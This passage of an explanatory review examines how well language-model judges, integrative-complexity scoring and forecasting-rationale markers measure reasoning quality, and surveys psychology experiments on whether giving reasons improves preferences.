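De Wynter and Yuan show that these models judged these debates poorly. Their conclusion that the models don't understand the task is a much broader claim. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later ones may do better. Long debates are also harder to score than short essays with an answer key.

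### When models agree with each other

Because human scores are expensive, some researchers instead check whether several models agree with each other. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) report in *From DQI to C-DQI* that Bosley, using the Discourse Quality Index, found agreement between models comparable to human standards. Shizgal and colleagues had several models score transcripts of 100 committee meetings in the Israeli parliament, using either the original index or new coding schemes that a model had written after reading academic papers, other transcripts or both. The models agreed most when they used schemes based on transcripts.

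Shizgal and colleagues argue that this agreement is meaningful because different companies train their models on different data, so the models should have different biases. But the models may still share some biases. If training on polished writing led all of them to associate polish with good reasoning, their scores would agree but be wrong.

The researchers accept that agreement doesn't establish validity, so they also compared the scores with a separate measure of quality. Another language model judged every run of three consecutive turns as good or bad deliberation, and people checked its judgements. All the schemes correlated with this measure at more than 0.58. This is some evidence of validity, but it mostly shows that models scoring detailed categories agree moderately well with a model giving an overall impression.

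### Length, polish and familiar text

A longer answer can score higher because it has more chances to include a rewarded phrase. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing one, a three-sentence answer has a 14% chance and a twelve-sentence answer has a 46% chance. Robertson and colleagues tried to limit the problem by recording only whether each phrase appeared, not how often. AutoIC divides documents into paragraphs of equal size, and its scores still predicted human scores after its developers controlled for superficial signs of complexity. LLM judges may also give longer answers higher scores, so researchers should pad some answers without adding reasons and check whether the scores rise.

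Automated essay scoring has similar problems. Scorers have been more reliable for students who don't struggle with writing, and students who get automated feedback mostly make surface-level changes to their essays. It is also hard to say how well language models score essays in general. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed the research and found that studies reported agreement in such different ways that they were difficult to compare directly. Many didn't clearly explain how they had designed their prompts, which is a serious omission if changing the set-up can eliminate agreement.

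Fluent text from a language model can also score well on measures meant for people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) used AQuA, an automated scorer of discussion quality, on 1,320 discussions between language models. These discussions averaged 2.94, almost the same as the 2.98 for a set of human discussions. The models gave justifications, showed respect and were almost never rude or sarcastic. However, their scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 compared with 0.43 for people. If people's answers score higher and become much more alike after they use a chatbot, researchers should suspect that people have borrowed the chatbot's wording.

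A language model judge may also prefer text like its own. In the debates that de Wynter and Yuan studied, the second speaker was always a language model, and the judges picked that speaker as the winner 62% of the time. The annotators did so only 37% of the time, partly because they declared many more draws. Without the draws, their figure is about 49%. The model always spoke second when it debated a person, so the judges may have preferred the second position rather than the model's writing.

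This possibility matters when the same model is both chatbot and judge, as in the trial by Li and colleagues. The judge scored what people wrote, but they had just spent seven minutes with the chatbot and may have picked up some of its phrases. Li and colleagues also checked a sample of 108 messages by hand.

Researchers can guard against many of these problems by testing the judge on text that wasn't used to develop its prompts. *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* describes developing prompts on a third of the hand-coded data, then testing the final versions on the rest. For a reflection aid, the hand-coded sample should include answers from people who used the aid and people who didn't, and coders shouldn't know which are which. A judge might agree well with coders on ordinary answers but overrate those written after a conversation with a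 chatbot, and an overall agreement figure could hide this.

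## Evidence from political archives and forecasting tournaments

Even software that matched trained coders perfectly would measure only how complex a text is. To find out whether complex reasoning goes with good judgement, researchers need to compare complexity scores with something outside the text, such as whether a crisis ended in war or whether a forecast came true. Historical archives allow a few such comparisons, and forecasting tournaments allow thousands with much clearer outcomes.

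### Wars, legislators and slavery

In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977), Suedfeld and Tetlock found that what governments said and wrote scored lower on integrative complexity in crises that led to war, including the summer of 1914, than in crises that ended peacefully, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Low integrative complexity before a war doesn't show that simple thinking helped to cause it. Leaders who have already decided to fight have little reason to write about trade-offs, so the decision may have come first. A fast-moving crisis might both reduce complexity and make war more likely. Such studies also cover very few crises. If researchers compare two crises that led to war with three that didn't, the two that led to war will have the lowest average scores one time in ten by chance alone, however many messages the coders score from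 each.

Peace is also an imperfect measure of good judgement, as Chamberlain's policy towards Nazi Germany shows. The relationship can reverse for other outcomes, as it did in the counselling sessions with smokers.

Research on legislators covers more people, but it compares the complexity of their statements with their politics and doesn't measure outcomes. Tetlock first studied speeches by United States senators. Those with extremely conservative voting records made less complex policy statements than moderates and liberals, even after he accounted for party, education, age, years in the Senate and the issues they discussed. But Tetlock points out that public speeches may reveal more about how senators try to influence people than about how they think. Politicians may also change their rhetoric around elections.

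He therefore turned to British members of parliament, whom the political scientist Robert Putnam had interviewed confidentially in 1967. They were candid enough to criticise their own parties and covered a wider political range than the senators. Moderate socialists, who wanted a limited expansion of public control of the economy, gave the most complex answers. Moderate conservatives came next, followed by extreme conservatives and extreme socialists, whose scores did not differ significantly.

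The value pluralism model predicts this order if moderate socialists care strongly about both freedom and equality while the other groups clearly favor one. But Labour was in government in 1967, so some moderate socialists may have given complex answers because they were dealing with budgets and trade-offs every day. That explanation works less well for the gap between moderate and extreme conservatives, who were all in opposition. Either way, we can't judge from the interviews whose policies were better.

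The debate over American slavery is more revealing, because hardly anyone now doubts which side was right. *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers* (Tetlock, Peterson and Berry, 1993) summarises research by Tetlock and others on how people argued about slavery before the Civil War. Simple thinkers were especially common among abolitionists and slavery's strongest defenders, while complex thinkers were especially common among centrist politicians who wanted a compromise that would preserve the union, avoid a war and leave slavery in place in many states.

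The best and worst positions therefore both scored lowest, and people who were willing to let slavery continue scored highest. The scoring rules help explain this, since an abolitionist who denied that slaveholders had any legitimate interest in owning people gave up one of the main ways to earn points.

The debate over slavery shows that someone can weigh several real considerations, connect them carefully and still reach a morally worse conclusion than an opponent who considers only one. Centrists were right, for example, that war was a serious danger. But the research doesn't show that complex thinking led anyone to tolerate slavery, because centrists had to hold together voters who disagreed, which would have encouraged complex arguments whatever they privately thought.

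### How complex thinkers come across

The "managers" in the paper by Tetlock and colleagues were 131 business students with an average age of about 28. Each wrote stories about six pictures, such as a man and a woman in a restaurant, and two coders scored the stories for integrative complexity. Ninety-four of the students also spent a weekend under observation. One team of assessors judged their personalities and another judged their performance in management exercises. Neither team knew the students' complexity scores.

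Students with higher complexity scores described themselves as more creative, independent and empathic, but the personality assessors rated them as less considerate (r = −0.29), less dependable (−0.29), more hostile (0.24) and more likely to exploit others (0.27). The management assessors gave them higher marks for initiative (0.22) and for being objective about themselves (0.21). Complexity was almost unrelated to scores on the verbal and quantitative parts of a business school admissions test.

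These correlations are small and numerous. On one list of 100 descriptions, 18 were significantly related to complexity, when about five would be by chance. The personality assessors may also have favoured students who cooperated cheerfully with a tiring weekend, as the simpler thinkers seem to have done. They judged complex women especially harshly, with a correlation between complexity and warmth of −0.43 for women and −0.05 for men. Most importantly, Tetlock and colleagues had no information on how the students' careers turned out, so we can't tell from the study which of them became better managers.

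A student could write a story in which two people's conflicting views both made sense and still strike observers as unsympathetic. This is a reason not to treat integrative complexity as a sign of consideration for others.

Tetlock and colleagues also cite earlier research in which complexity had drawbacks for judgement itself. Complex thinkers tended to procrastinate over difficult decisions or pass them to someone else. They were also especially likely to look for relevance in irrelevant information, and became less confident in their predictions as a result. Suppose the resident has good evidence that a bakery in the town centre would survive a closure. If she then learns that the baker collects stamps, she should ignore it, but a complex thinker might find a reason why it matters and become less sure.

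### Experts who draw on many ideas

Tetlock found a similar mixture of advantages and disadvantages among political experts. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), nearly 300 experts estimated the probabilities of political and economic events over about two decades. He used a questionnaire on thinking style to distinguish "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. The foxes estimated probabilities more accurately, partly because they made fewer extreme predictions that turned out wrong.

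But the foxes did worse when Tetlock asked them to imagine in detail the different ways events could unfold. An outcome tends to seem more likely once someone has pictured how it could happen, and the foxes found so many scenarios plausible that their probabilities added up to well over 100%. For example, an expert might start by giving a government a 50% chance of surviving the year and a 50% chance of falling. After picturing several routes to each outcome, she might put both at 70%, for an impossible total of 140%. Hedgehogs were less vulnerable because they readily dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their main idea.

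This is some of the best evidence that open-minded people make better judgements, although it concerns the thinking style experts reported on a questionnaire, not the complexity of particular texts. The scenario exercises suggest a risk for designers of reflection aids. A chatbot that asks the resident to imagine one possibility after another may leave her with a richer answer but a worse sense of which possibilities are likely.

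### Scoring explanations in a forecasting tournament

Forecasting tournaments are a better test of text scores because many people explain their forecasts in writing. The largest such test is *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, which Christopher Karvetski, Sheldon Huang and colleagues published in June 2026. It uses data from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for events such as six-party talks with North Korea resuming before 2014, and could add a written rationale.

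Researchers had already used older software to look for signs of good forecasting in these rationales. In 2022, Karvetski and other colleagues trained a program to detect whether a forecaster compared an event with similar past cases, which psychologists call taking the outside view. This was among the features most closely related to accuracy. The other strong predictor in research up to that point was AutoIC's score for dialectical complexity. Neither result shows that reasoning in these ways made forecasters more accurate. Looking up past cases, for example, takes effort, and people who make that effort may forecast better for other reasons.

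For the new study, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues described sixty patterns of reasoning, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. They predicted in advance whether each would be associated with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. For example, they linked using statistics from past events to better accuracy, and oversimplifying a complex situation or looking only for confirming evidence to worse accuracy. GPT-4o then scored every rationale on every pattern, giving 0 for no evidence, 1 for some evidence and 2 for clear evidence.

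They kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question and dropped those under ten words, many of which were stock phrases such as "Affirming prior forecast". This left 55,463 forecasts with rationales. The median rationale was 35 words long.

Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster says 80%, the recent crowd says 60%, and the event happens. Her Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the crowd's is 0.16, so she beats the crowd by 0.12. If the event doesn't happen, she scores 0.64 to the crowd's 0.36 and loses by 0.28.

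Luck has a big effect on how accurate a single forecast looks. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and the crowd gives it less, she will score worse than the crowd one time in five even if 80% is exactly right. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues therefore also measured each forecaster's average accuracy over a season, relative to others on the same questions. They did this for 1,770 cases in which someone had written rationales for at least ten questions in a season.

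The researchers used a statistical model to combine the patterns into one score, then tested the score on forecasts they had not used to build it. They built a second score the same way from word count and 122 older text measures, including AutoIC's.

| What the score predicts | Cases | r, LLM-scored patterns | r, older text measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one forecast | 55,463 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
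| A forecaster's accuracy over a season | 1,770 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

If scores and accuracy followed bell curves, an r of 0.19 would mean that, of two forecasts picked at random, the one with the better-scored rationale would be more accurate about 56% of the time. For two forecasters and an r of 0.51, the one with the better-scored rationales would be more accurate about 67% of the time.

When the researchers used one season to predict the next, the pattern score had a low average correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts (0.16), but nothing else they tried did much better. The correlation for the forecaster's own past accuracy was 0.13. For whole seasons, past accuracy was clearly better (0.70 compared with 0.55). Someone who knows a forecaster's record should rely mainly on that, and the pattern score is most useful when there is no record.

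Two features of the design make the results look like slightly stronger evidence about reasoning than they are. First, GPT-4o saw the forecast as well as the rationale. The pattern with the largest positive weight was whether the two matched, for example whether someone who called an event unlikely also gave it a low probability. Older measures that used only the text couldn't detect this. Second, people score higher on accuracy over a season if they update their forecasts as news comes in, so part of the 0.51 may reflect diligence during the season rather than how well people reasoned in their first rationale.

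### Complexity and open-mindedness on their own

The correlation of 0.39 is for all the older measures combined, so we can't use it to judge how well complexity alone predicts accuracy. None of the older measures had a correlation above 0.03 with the accuracy of single forecasts, or above 0.28 with accuracy over a season, so the correlations for AutoIC's scores can't be higher than these.

The statistical models also show what complexity adds to the other measures. They are LASSO regressions, which give a weight of zero to any measure that adds too little to the prediction. The table shows the weights for complexity and open-mindedness, with one of the strongest measures from each model for comparison. Each weight is the change in predicted accuracy when a measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

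| Measure | Weight, one forecast | Weight, whole season |
|---|---|---|
| **Older text measures** | | |
| Integrative complexity (AutoIC) | 0 | 0 |
| Dialectical complexity (AutoIC) | 0 | 0.004 |
| Elaborative complexity (AutoIC) | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison with similar past cases | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| **LLM-scored patterns** | | |
| Dialectical reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Elaborative reasoning | −0.001 | 0 |
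| Actively open-minded | 0 | 0.003 |
| Forecast matches rationale | 0.023 | 0.046 |

Complexity and open-mindedness added very little. Dialectical complexity did better than elaborative complexity, as one would expect if considering opposing evidence helps, but its weight was less than a tenth of that for comparison with past cases.

A measure with a weight of zero can still be related to accuracy, because LASSO often drops one of two measures that overlap. In the model for whole seasons, oversimplification was the pattern with the largest negative weight (−0.036), and looking only for confirming evidence also had a negative weight (−0.017). A forecaster who weighs conflicting evidence will usually avoid both faults, so these two weights may already account for much of the benefit of open-mindedness.

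The test of complexity was also weak. AutoIC agrees only modestly with trained coders on single paragraphs, and most of these rationales were shorter than a typical paragraph. The dialectical pattern only measures whether a forecaster acknowledges factors that point in different directions, and Karvetski, Huang and colleagues describe it as a preliminary indicator, not a replacement for the seven-point scale. Trained coders might have found a stronger relationship, but this dataset offers little support for the claim that complex reasoning leads to better judgement.

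### Weak reasoning is easier to identify

The pattern scores were much better at identifying poor forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by their rationales' scores. The lowest group did worse than the crowd by an average of 0.13, and the third-lowest by 0.04. Accuracy rose by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

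Results for whole seasons were similar but less extreme. Average accuracy rose by 0.24 across the bottom three groups, 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the top three.

This is plausible, since some faults in reasoning, such as ignoring the deadline in the question, almost guarantee a poor forecast. Among people who avoid them, accuracy depends more on knowledge and luck, which a reader can't easily judge from 35 words. This also limits how the scores can be used. Keeping only the forecasts with the best-scored rationales barely improved the crowd's forecast. Choosing people with high average scores worked better.

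If the same is true of reflection aids, an improvement from a very poor answer to a reasonable one is more meaningful than an equal improvement from reasonable to impressive. Researchers should therefore report how many answers remain very poor, as well as the average score.

### What human readers reward

In the tournament's final season, other forecasters also rated some rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness, using a checklist of good forecasting practices. For the 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average rating correlated at only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the pattern score.

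The raters usually preferred the patterns that went with accuracy, but they gave some features far too much weight and others far too little. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the length of a rationale (measured as the square root of its word count), although length was unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts. They also liked rationales full of facts, and they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast.

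Forecasters who wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate over a season (r = 0.24), perhaps because those who put more effort into writing also updated their forecasts more often. The comparison is a little unfair to the raters, who saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the forecast.

Human judgement did better in a later study of forecasting teams, in which people rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts. Across 42,809 rationales, these ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the pattern score did (0.19 compared with 0.16), but the pattern score was still better at identifying accurate forecasters (0.46 compared with 0.33). The human ratings were again strongly correlated with length (r = 0.53).

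People are not always worse judges than the software, but in both studies they favored longer texts. This would be a serious problem in a trial where one group writes with help from a chatbot, because chatbots make it easy to write more.

### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4o's training data extends to October 2023, so its scores for the first dataset may have reflected how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out, with lower scores for rationales that supported the wrong outcome. The second dataset avoids this problem because its questions were resolved in the summer of 2025. The researchers applied the original weights to the new rationales without retraining the statistical model, and the correlations were only slightly lower than before. Training data about the outcomes therefore can't explain most of the result.

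GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar but not identical scores to the same rationales (kappa = 0.59). They agreed well on clear-cut patterns, such as whether a forecaster cited opinion polls, but kappa was below 0.20 on some others. Gemini's scores still predicted accuracy about as well overall as GPT-4o's (0.15 for single forecasts and 0.54 for whole seasons). The average kappa between pairs of human raters in the tournament was 0.24, but they were giving one overall judgement of quality, which is harder to agree on than a specific pattern.

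Small changes to the instructions, such as shuffling the patterns or changing the output format, left 82% to 95% of GPT-4o's scores unchanged. But when the researchers asked it to score one pattern at a time, only about 60% stayed the same. They suggest that scoring related patterns together helps the model tell them apart. If so, anyone who adds or removes patterns for a new purpose may change the scores on all the others, and should recheck the whole set.

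The link between scores and accuracy is also correlational. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues report that forecasters randomly assigned to training in probability scored higher on patterns such as statistical reasoning. This shows that training can raise the scores, but not that higher scores make forecasts more accurate, which anyone testing a reflection aid would need to know. People who naturally reason well may write high-scoring rationales, while someone who learns to imitate those rationales may forecast no better than before.

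### From forecasts to preferences

All of this depends on knowing how the forecasts turned out. The researchers could give extreme confidence a negative weight because confident forecasts often turned out wrong. The resident's preference about cars has no such outcome, so researchers would have nothing to learn the weights from.

Her answer contains some forecasts, such as that the shops will lose trade. A researcher could ask her for the probability that their takings will fall by more than 10% within a year of a closure, but that forecast can be checked only if the town goes ahead with the closure. Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much lost trade is acceptable in return for cleaner air.

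Some of the patterns would also mean something different in a statement of preference than in a forecast. The researchers expected personal anecdotes and political preferences to accompany less accurate forecasts, which is reasonable because what a forecaster wants has no bearing on whether talks with North Korea will resume. Both were too rare in the rationales to test. In the resident's answer, however, her mother's difficulty in walking is one of the best reasons she gives, and a system that penalised it as an anecdote would lower her score for saying what matters to her.

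Other patterns apply more naturally to preferences. A researcher could check whether a person's conclusion follows from her reasons, much as GPT-4o checked whether forecasts matched their rationales, and a preference that contradicts its own reasons is a bad sign whatever the outcome. Ignoring obvious evidence is a fault in both forecasts and preferences. But the patterns would still need weights, and a researcher who chose them would be deciding what makes a preference good, whereas the tournament researchers could find out what makes a forecast accurate.

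## Experiments on giving reasons before choosing

Forecasters who write better explanations may forecast well for other reasons, such as taking more care over everything they do. To test whether reasoning improves preferences, researchers have to get randomly chosen people to reason more and compare their preferences with everyone else's. Psychologists have run many experiments like this, and in some of the best known, people who gave reasons chose worse.

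### Jams, courses and posters

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams, then half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one and the other half explained their choice of university major. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who wrote about their major and 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams.

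A second study asked 243 students which courses they wanted to take. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that students who analysed their reasons may have focused on the wrong criteria, while those who evaluated every attribute may have stopped seeing much difference between the courses. A reflection aid that takes the resident through a long checklist could also make the options seem more alike.

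The criterion in both studies is debatable. The "experts" on courses were students who had evaluated them, and a student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raise this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. They designed an experiment in which people judged their own choices several weeks later.

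In one experiment, 43 women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women, chosen at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All the women rated the posters and then chose one to take home as an unexpected gift. An average of 25 days later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it.

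| | Gave no reasons | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of art posters (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose an art poster | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction (standardised) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The women who gave reasons were happy with their posters at first. Among the women who chose art posters, those who gave reasons rated their choice 8.50 on average, compared with 7.85 for those who gave none. The difference in satisfaction appeared only later, so measuring it only on the day would have missed it. Trials of reflection aids that end when the conversation does would also miss a delayed difference.

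The later difference is statistically significant, with a d of about 0.73. But the researchers reached only 40 of the women, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4.

### Saying what is easy to say

Wilson and colleagues think people often can't say exactly why they like something, so they list reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. People then shift their preference towards what those reasons imply. Over the following weeks the reasons fade, and people go back to judging the object as they usually do.

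Suppose someone is choosing between a poster of a painting and a poster of a cat. She judges them by mood, which is hard to describe, and humour, which is easy to describe. The painting scores 8 for mood and 1 for humour, and the cat scores 3 and 7. If she normally gives mood 80% of the weight and humour the rest, the painting wins by 6.6 to 3.8. If writing down her reasons reduces the weight on mood to 30%, the cat wins by 5.8 to 3.1, and she takes it home. When her usual weights return, she rates the cat at 3.8, below the 6.6 she would give the painting.

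The women's written reasons fit this account. On average, the women gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For the paintings, the averages were much closer, at 1.59 and 1.20, although nearly everyone who gave no reasons chose a painting. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons correlated at 0.93 with her ratings.

The jam tasters' ratings also closely matched their reasons, and The MIT Press Reader suggests that the tasters may have been trying to look consistent. This explanation is less convincing for the poster experiment, because the experimenter threw the written reasons away in front of the women, who then rated the posters anonymously and chose one while alone.

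One result fits the account less well. If giving reasons lowered satisfaction only by leading women to choose the wrong poster, those who gave reasons but still chose a painting should have been as satisfied as those who chose a painting without giving reasons. Their average satisfaction was −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the women who gave no reasons. The groups had only 14 and 19 members, and membership depended partly on what the women chose, so the gap may mean little. But analysing reasons could also have made people more critical of whichever poster they took home.

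These results are a problem for judging reasoning by whether a person's conclusion follows from her reasons. The women's ratings followed almost perfectly from their reasons, but those reasons were a poor sample of what they cared about.

### When explaining a preference does harm

The harm seems to depend on how much people know. Wilson and colleagues divided the women by how many art courses they had taken. Average satisfaction was 0.21 without reasons and −0.54 with them among women who had taken fewer courses, and 0.14 and −0.02 among those who had taken more. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, but it matches an earlier experiment in which analysing reasons changed the attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot. Knowledgeable people tend to have beliefs that all support the same attitude, so it matters less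 which ones they mention.

The kind of choice probably matters too. Wilson and colleagues expect little harm when someone explains why she likes a can opener, because there are only a few plausible reasons and they are likely to be the real ones. They also report that people can focus on how they feel about something, without explaining why, and not change their attitude. Longer analysis might also help, but in another of their studies, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

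Direct replications of the jam study are hard to find. Most students in the study also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their ratings, so they may have been describing faded memories. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

These experiments do not show that people choose better without thinking. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made nearly that claim about complex choices. In one of their studies, 60% of people picked the best of four fictional cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25% of those who had spent the time deliberating. Several teams could not replicate the effect, including Calvillo and Penaloza (2009) in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose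 the best option whether they had deliberated or not.

Researchers usually decided for themselves which car was "best", sometimes giving the number of cupholders as much weight as fuel economy. When researchers asked participants how important each feature was, most participants chose the car that their own answers favoured, regardless of how they had spent the time before choosing. Comparing choices with participants' own answers is a better test than comparing them with a researcher's weights, but it assumes that people can state what matters to them, and the poster experiment gives reason to doubt that.

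### Accountability and irrelevant information

Druckman suggests that people form opinions more carefully when they expect to have to justify them. In *Accountability* (1989), Tetlock and Richard Boettger tested how this expectation affects predictions. Participants predicted students' grades from a mix of useful information, such as how many hours a student worked each week, and irrelevant information.

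Participants who expected to justify their predictions thought about the students in a more integratively complex way, but irrelevant details also weakened their predictions more. Psychologists call this weakening the dilution effect, and earlier research had found the same fault in complex thinkers.

For example, suppose the resident thinks the bakery has a 50% chance of surviving a closure, and its accounts are four times as likely to look healthy if it will survive as if it will fail. Seeing healthy accounts should raise her confidence to 80%. The baker's stamp collection is equally likely either way, so learning about it should leave her at 80%. But if she treats it as evidence for 50% and averages that with the 80%, she drops to 65%.

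Accountable participants also responded more to useful extra information, so accountability made them use more information, both useful and useless, without making them better at telling the two apart. Some may have wanted to look thoughtful, and it was also reasonable to assume that a researcher wouldn't give them useless facts. The resident could make the same assumption about a chatbot and give weight to everything it mentions.

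This is the clearest experimental case of complexity rising while accuracy falls, because the same instruction raised the complexity score and made a known error worse. This doesn't show that accountability always harms judgement, since in ordinary life people can often find out which details are relevant.

### Considering the opposite

Other experiments got better results by making people reason in a particular direction. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People normally find the study that supports their own view more convincing and come away holding that view more strongly.

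Telling readers to be as fair and unbiased as possible made no real difference. The researchers told another group to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Those readers judged the two studies much more evenly, and their views did not become more extreme. Most people probably think they are already being fair, so they don't change how they read when told to be fair, but they can use the question to check specific judgments.

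*Reasons for Confidence* (1980), by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, has a similar result for factual questions, where answers can be checked. People were less overconfident after writing down a reason their answer might be wrong. Writing down a reason it might be right didn't help, presumably because they had already thought of some.

In argument-repertoire terms, an additional reason was useful only if it supported the other side. But neither experiment shows that people ended up with better preferences. A supporter of the death penalty who reads the evidence on deterrence fairly has better-founded beliefs about deterrence, but she may support the death penalty because she thinks murderers deserve it.

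### Listing reasons or explaining mechanisms

A person can give several reasons for a policy without knowing how it would work. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, suspected that strong political views often depend on people not noticing this gap in their knowledge. A reason can appeal to a value, a rule or a feeling, but to explain a mechanism, people have to describe step by step how the policy leads to its effects. For example, "the shops will lose trade" is a reason to oppose a parking restriction. Explaining the mechanism would require describing where drivers would park instead, how many would still come, and which shops depend on them.

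In the first of three experiments, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each then tried to explain how two of them work. Afterward, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Their positions also became slightly more moderate. Among those who rated their positions both before and after explaining, the average distance from the midpoint, which could range from 0 to 3, fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

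The second experiment randomly assigned people either to explain mechanisms or to list reasons for their position. Explaining made their positions more moderate, whereas listing reasons didn't change how extreme they were. But the difference between the two tasks was at the edge of statistical significance, and the analysis included only 112 people.

In the third experiment, 92 people could keep a 20-cent bonus or give it to a group campaigning on the issue. Those who began with the strongest views were less likely to donate after explaining the mechanism than after listing reasons.

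Later studies have not replicated the finding about moderation. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran two close replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and tested the third with another 343, all under plans registered in advance. People again felt that they understood policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were no more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found more extreme positions among people who had put their understanding into words. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists both attempts as failures.

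Crawford and Ruscio replicated an older finding that people hold their beliefs more strongly after justifying them. Fernbach and colleagues had found no such effect overall, but they did find it among people who gave only an evaluation of the policy as their reason. In Blumenau's British experiment, giving reasons barely changed people's opinions, which also suggests that any effect is small.

The fall in felt understanding is more reliable, but it may not mean that people have found a particular gap in their knowledge. Meyers, Budge and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that it also occurs when people try to explain something unrelated. If failing to explain a zip makes the resident less sure that she understands traffic policy, her confidence has fallen without her learning anything about traffic. Feeling less knowledgeable also doesn't seem to make people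 more tolerant. In *I Know That I Know Nothing*, Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo tested whether it would weaken the link between disagreeing with a group and being prejudiced against it. Their first experiment, with 296 people, did not support this.

### Reading the facts or writing down a view

Reflection aids often supply information and ask questions in the same conversation, which makes it hard to tell which of the two has an effect. One experiment separated the two. Researchers randomly assigned 83 students in Singapore to read briefing materials about the country's foreign workforce, answer four open questions about their opinions on the issue, do both, or do neither.

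Students who read the briefing were less hostile to foreign workers, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to give their opinions in public, perhaps because the issue now seemed more complicated. Answering the questions did not change students' attitudes, but it made students more certain that their attitudes were correct, by 0.70 points on a nine-point scale.

One would expect this pattern if people who reflect without new information mostly find support for what they already think. It is also a reason for caution about what unaided reflection can achieve in trials that use it as a comparison, such as the one by Li and colleagues. But each group had only about 20 students. Of the twelve tests the researchers ran on attitudes, certainty and willingness to speak, three were statistically significant. A combined test of both kinds of certainty was not. The result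 needs to be repeated with a much larger sample before anyone relies on it.

The students' answers averaged 163 words, and some considered both local people and foreign workers. A coder might well have scored them highly. But writing the answers left the students' attitudes unchanged and made them more certain of their views, which a researcher couldn't have known from the text alone.

### Which criteria bear on a preference

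These experiments disagree partly because they define a good outcome differently.

| Criterion | Where researchers used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Jams and courses | People can reasonably want different things |
| Later satisfaction | Posters | People live only with the option they chose |
| Accuracy | Grades and factual questions | It applies to beliefs, not to what people value |
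| Moderation | Policy explanations | An extreme position can be right |

Later satisfaction is the outcome most relevant to preference quality because it bears directly on whether a preference served the person who held it. It also comes closest to Druckman's ideal test of whether people would choose the same way after seeing the consequences. Participants cannot live with both posters, but random assignment lets researchers compare groups who reached their choices differently. Satisfaction is still an imperfect measure, since people can get used to a bad choice or come to dislike a good one for unrelated reasons.

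Later happiness with a choice is harder to use as a measure in politics. The resident will live with whatever the town decides, even if she prefers something else, so her happiness a year later is weak evidence of the quality of her opinion. A researcher could instead ask her some weeks later whether she still agrees with her earlier answer, without asking for reasons. If she has returned to her original view without learning anything new, the aid probably changed what was on her mind that day more than what she wanted.

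Accuracy matters for the part of a preference that depends on facts. If the resident opposes the closure only because she expects the shops to suffer, and they wouldn't, correcting that belief would improve her preference. Agreement with experts is useful for the same part, but it is a poor guide to how much she should value clean air.

Moderation is the weakest sign of better reasoning. People can move towards the middle because they see the merits of the other side, feel less sure of everything, or have considered so many factors that the options look alike. Fernbach and colleagues cite a 1982 study in which people who rated six features of a chocolate-chip cookie judged it less extremely than people who rated two, though that doesn't mean they judged it better.

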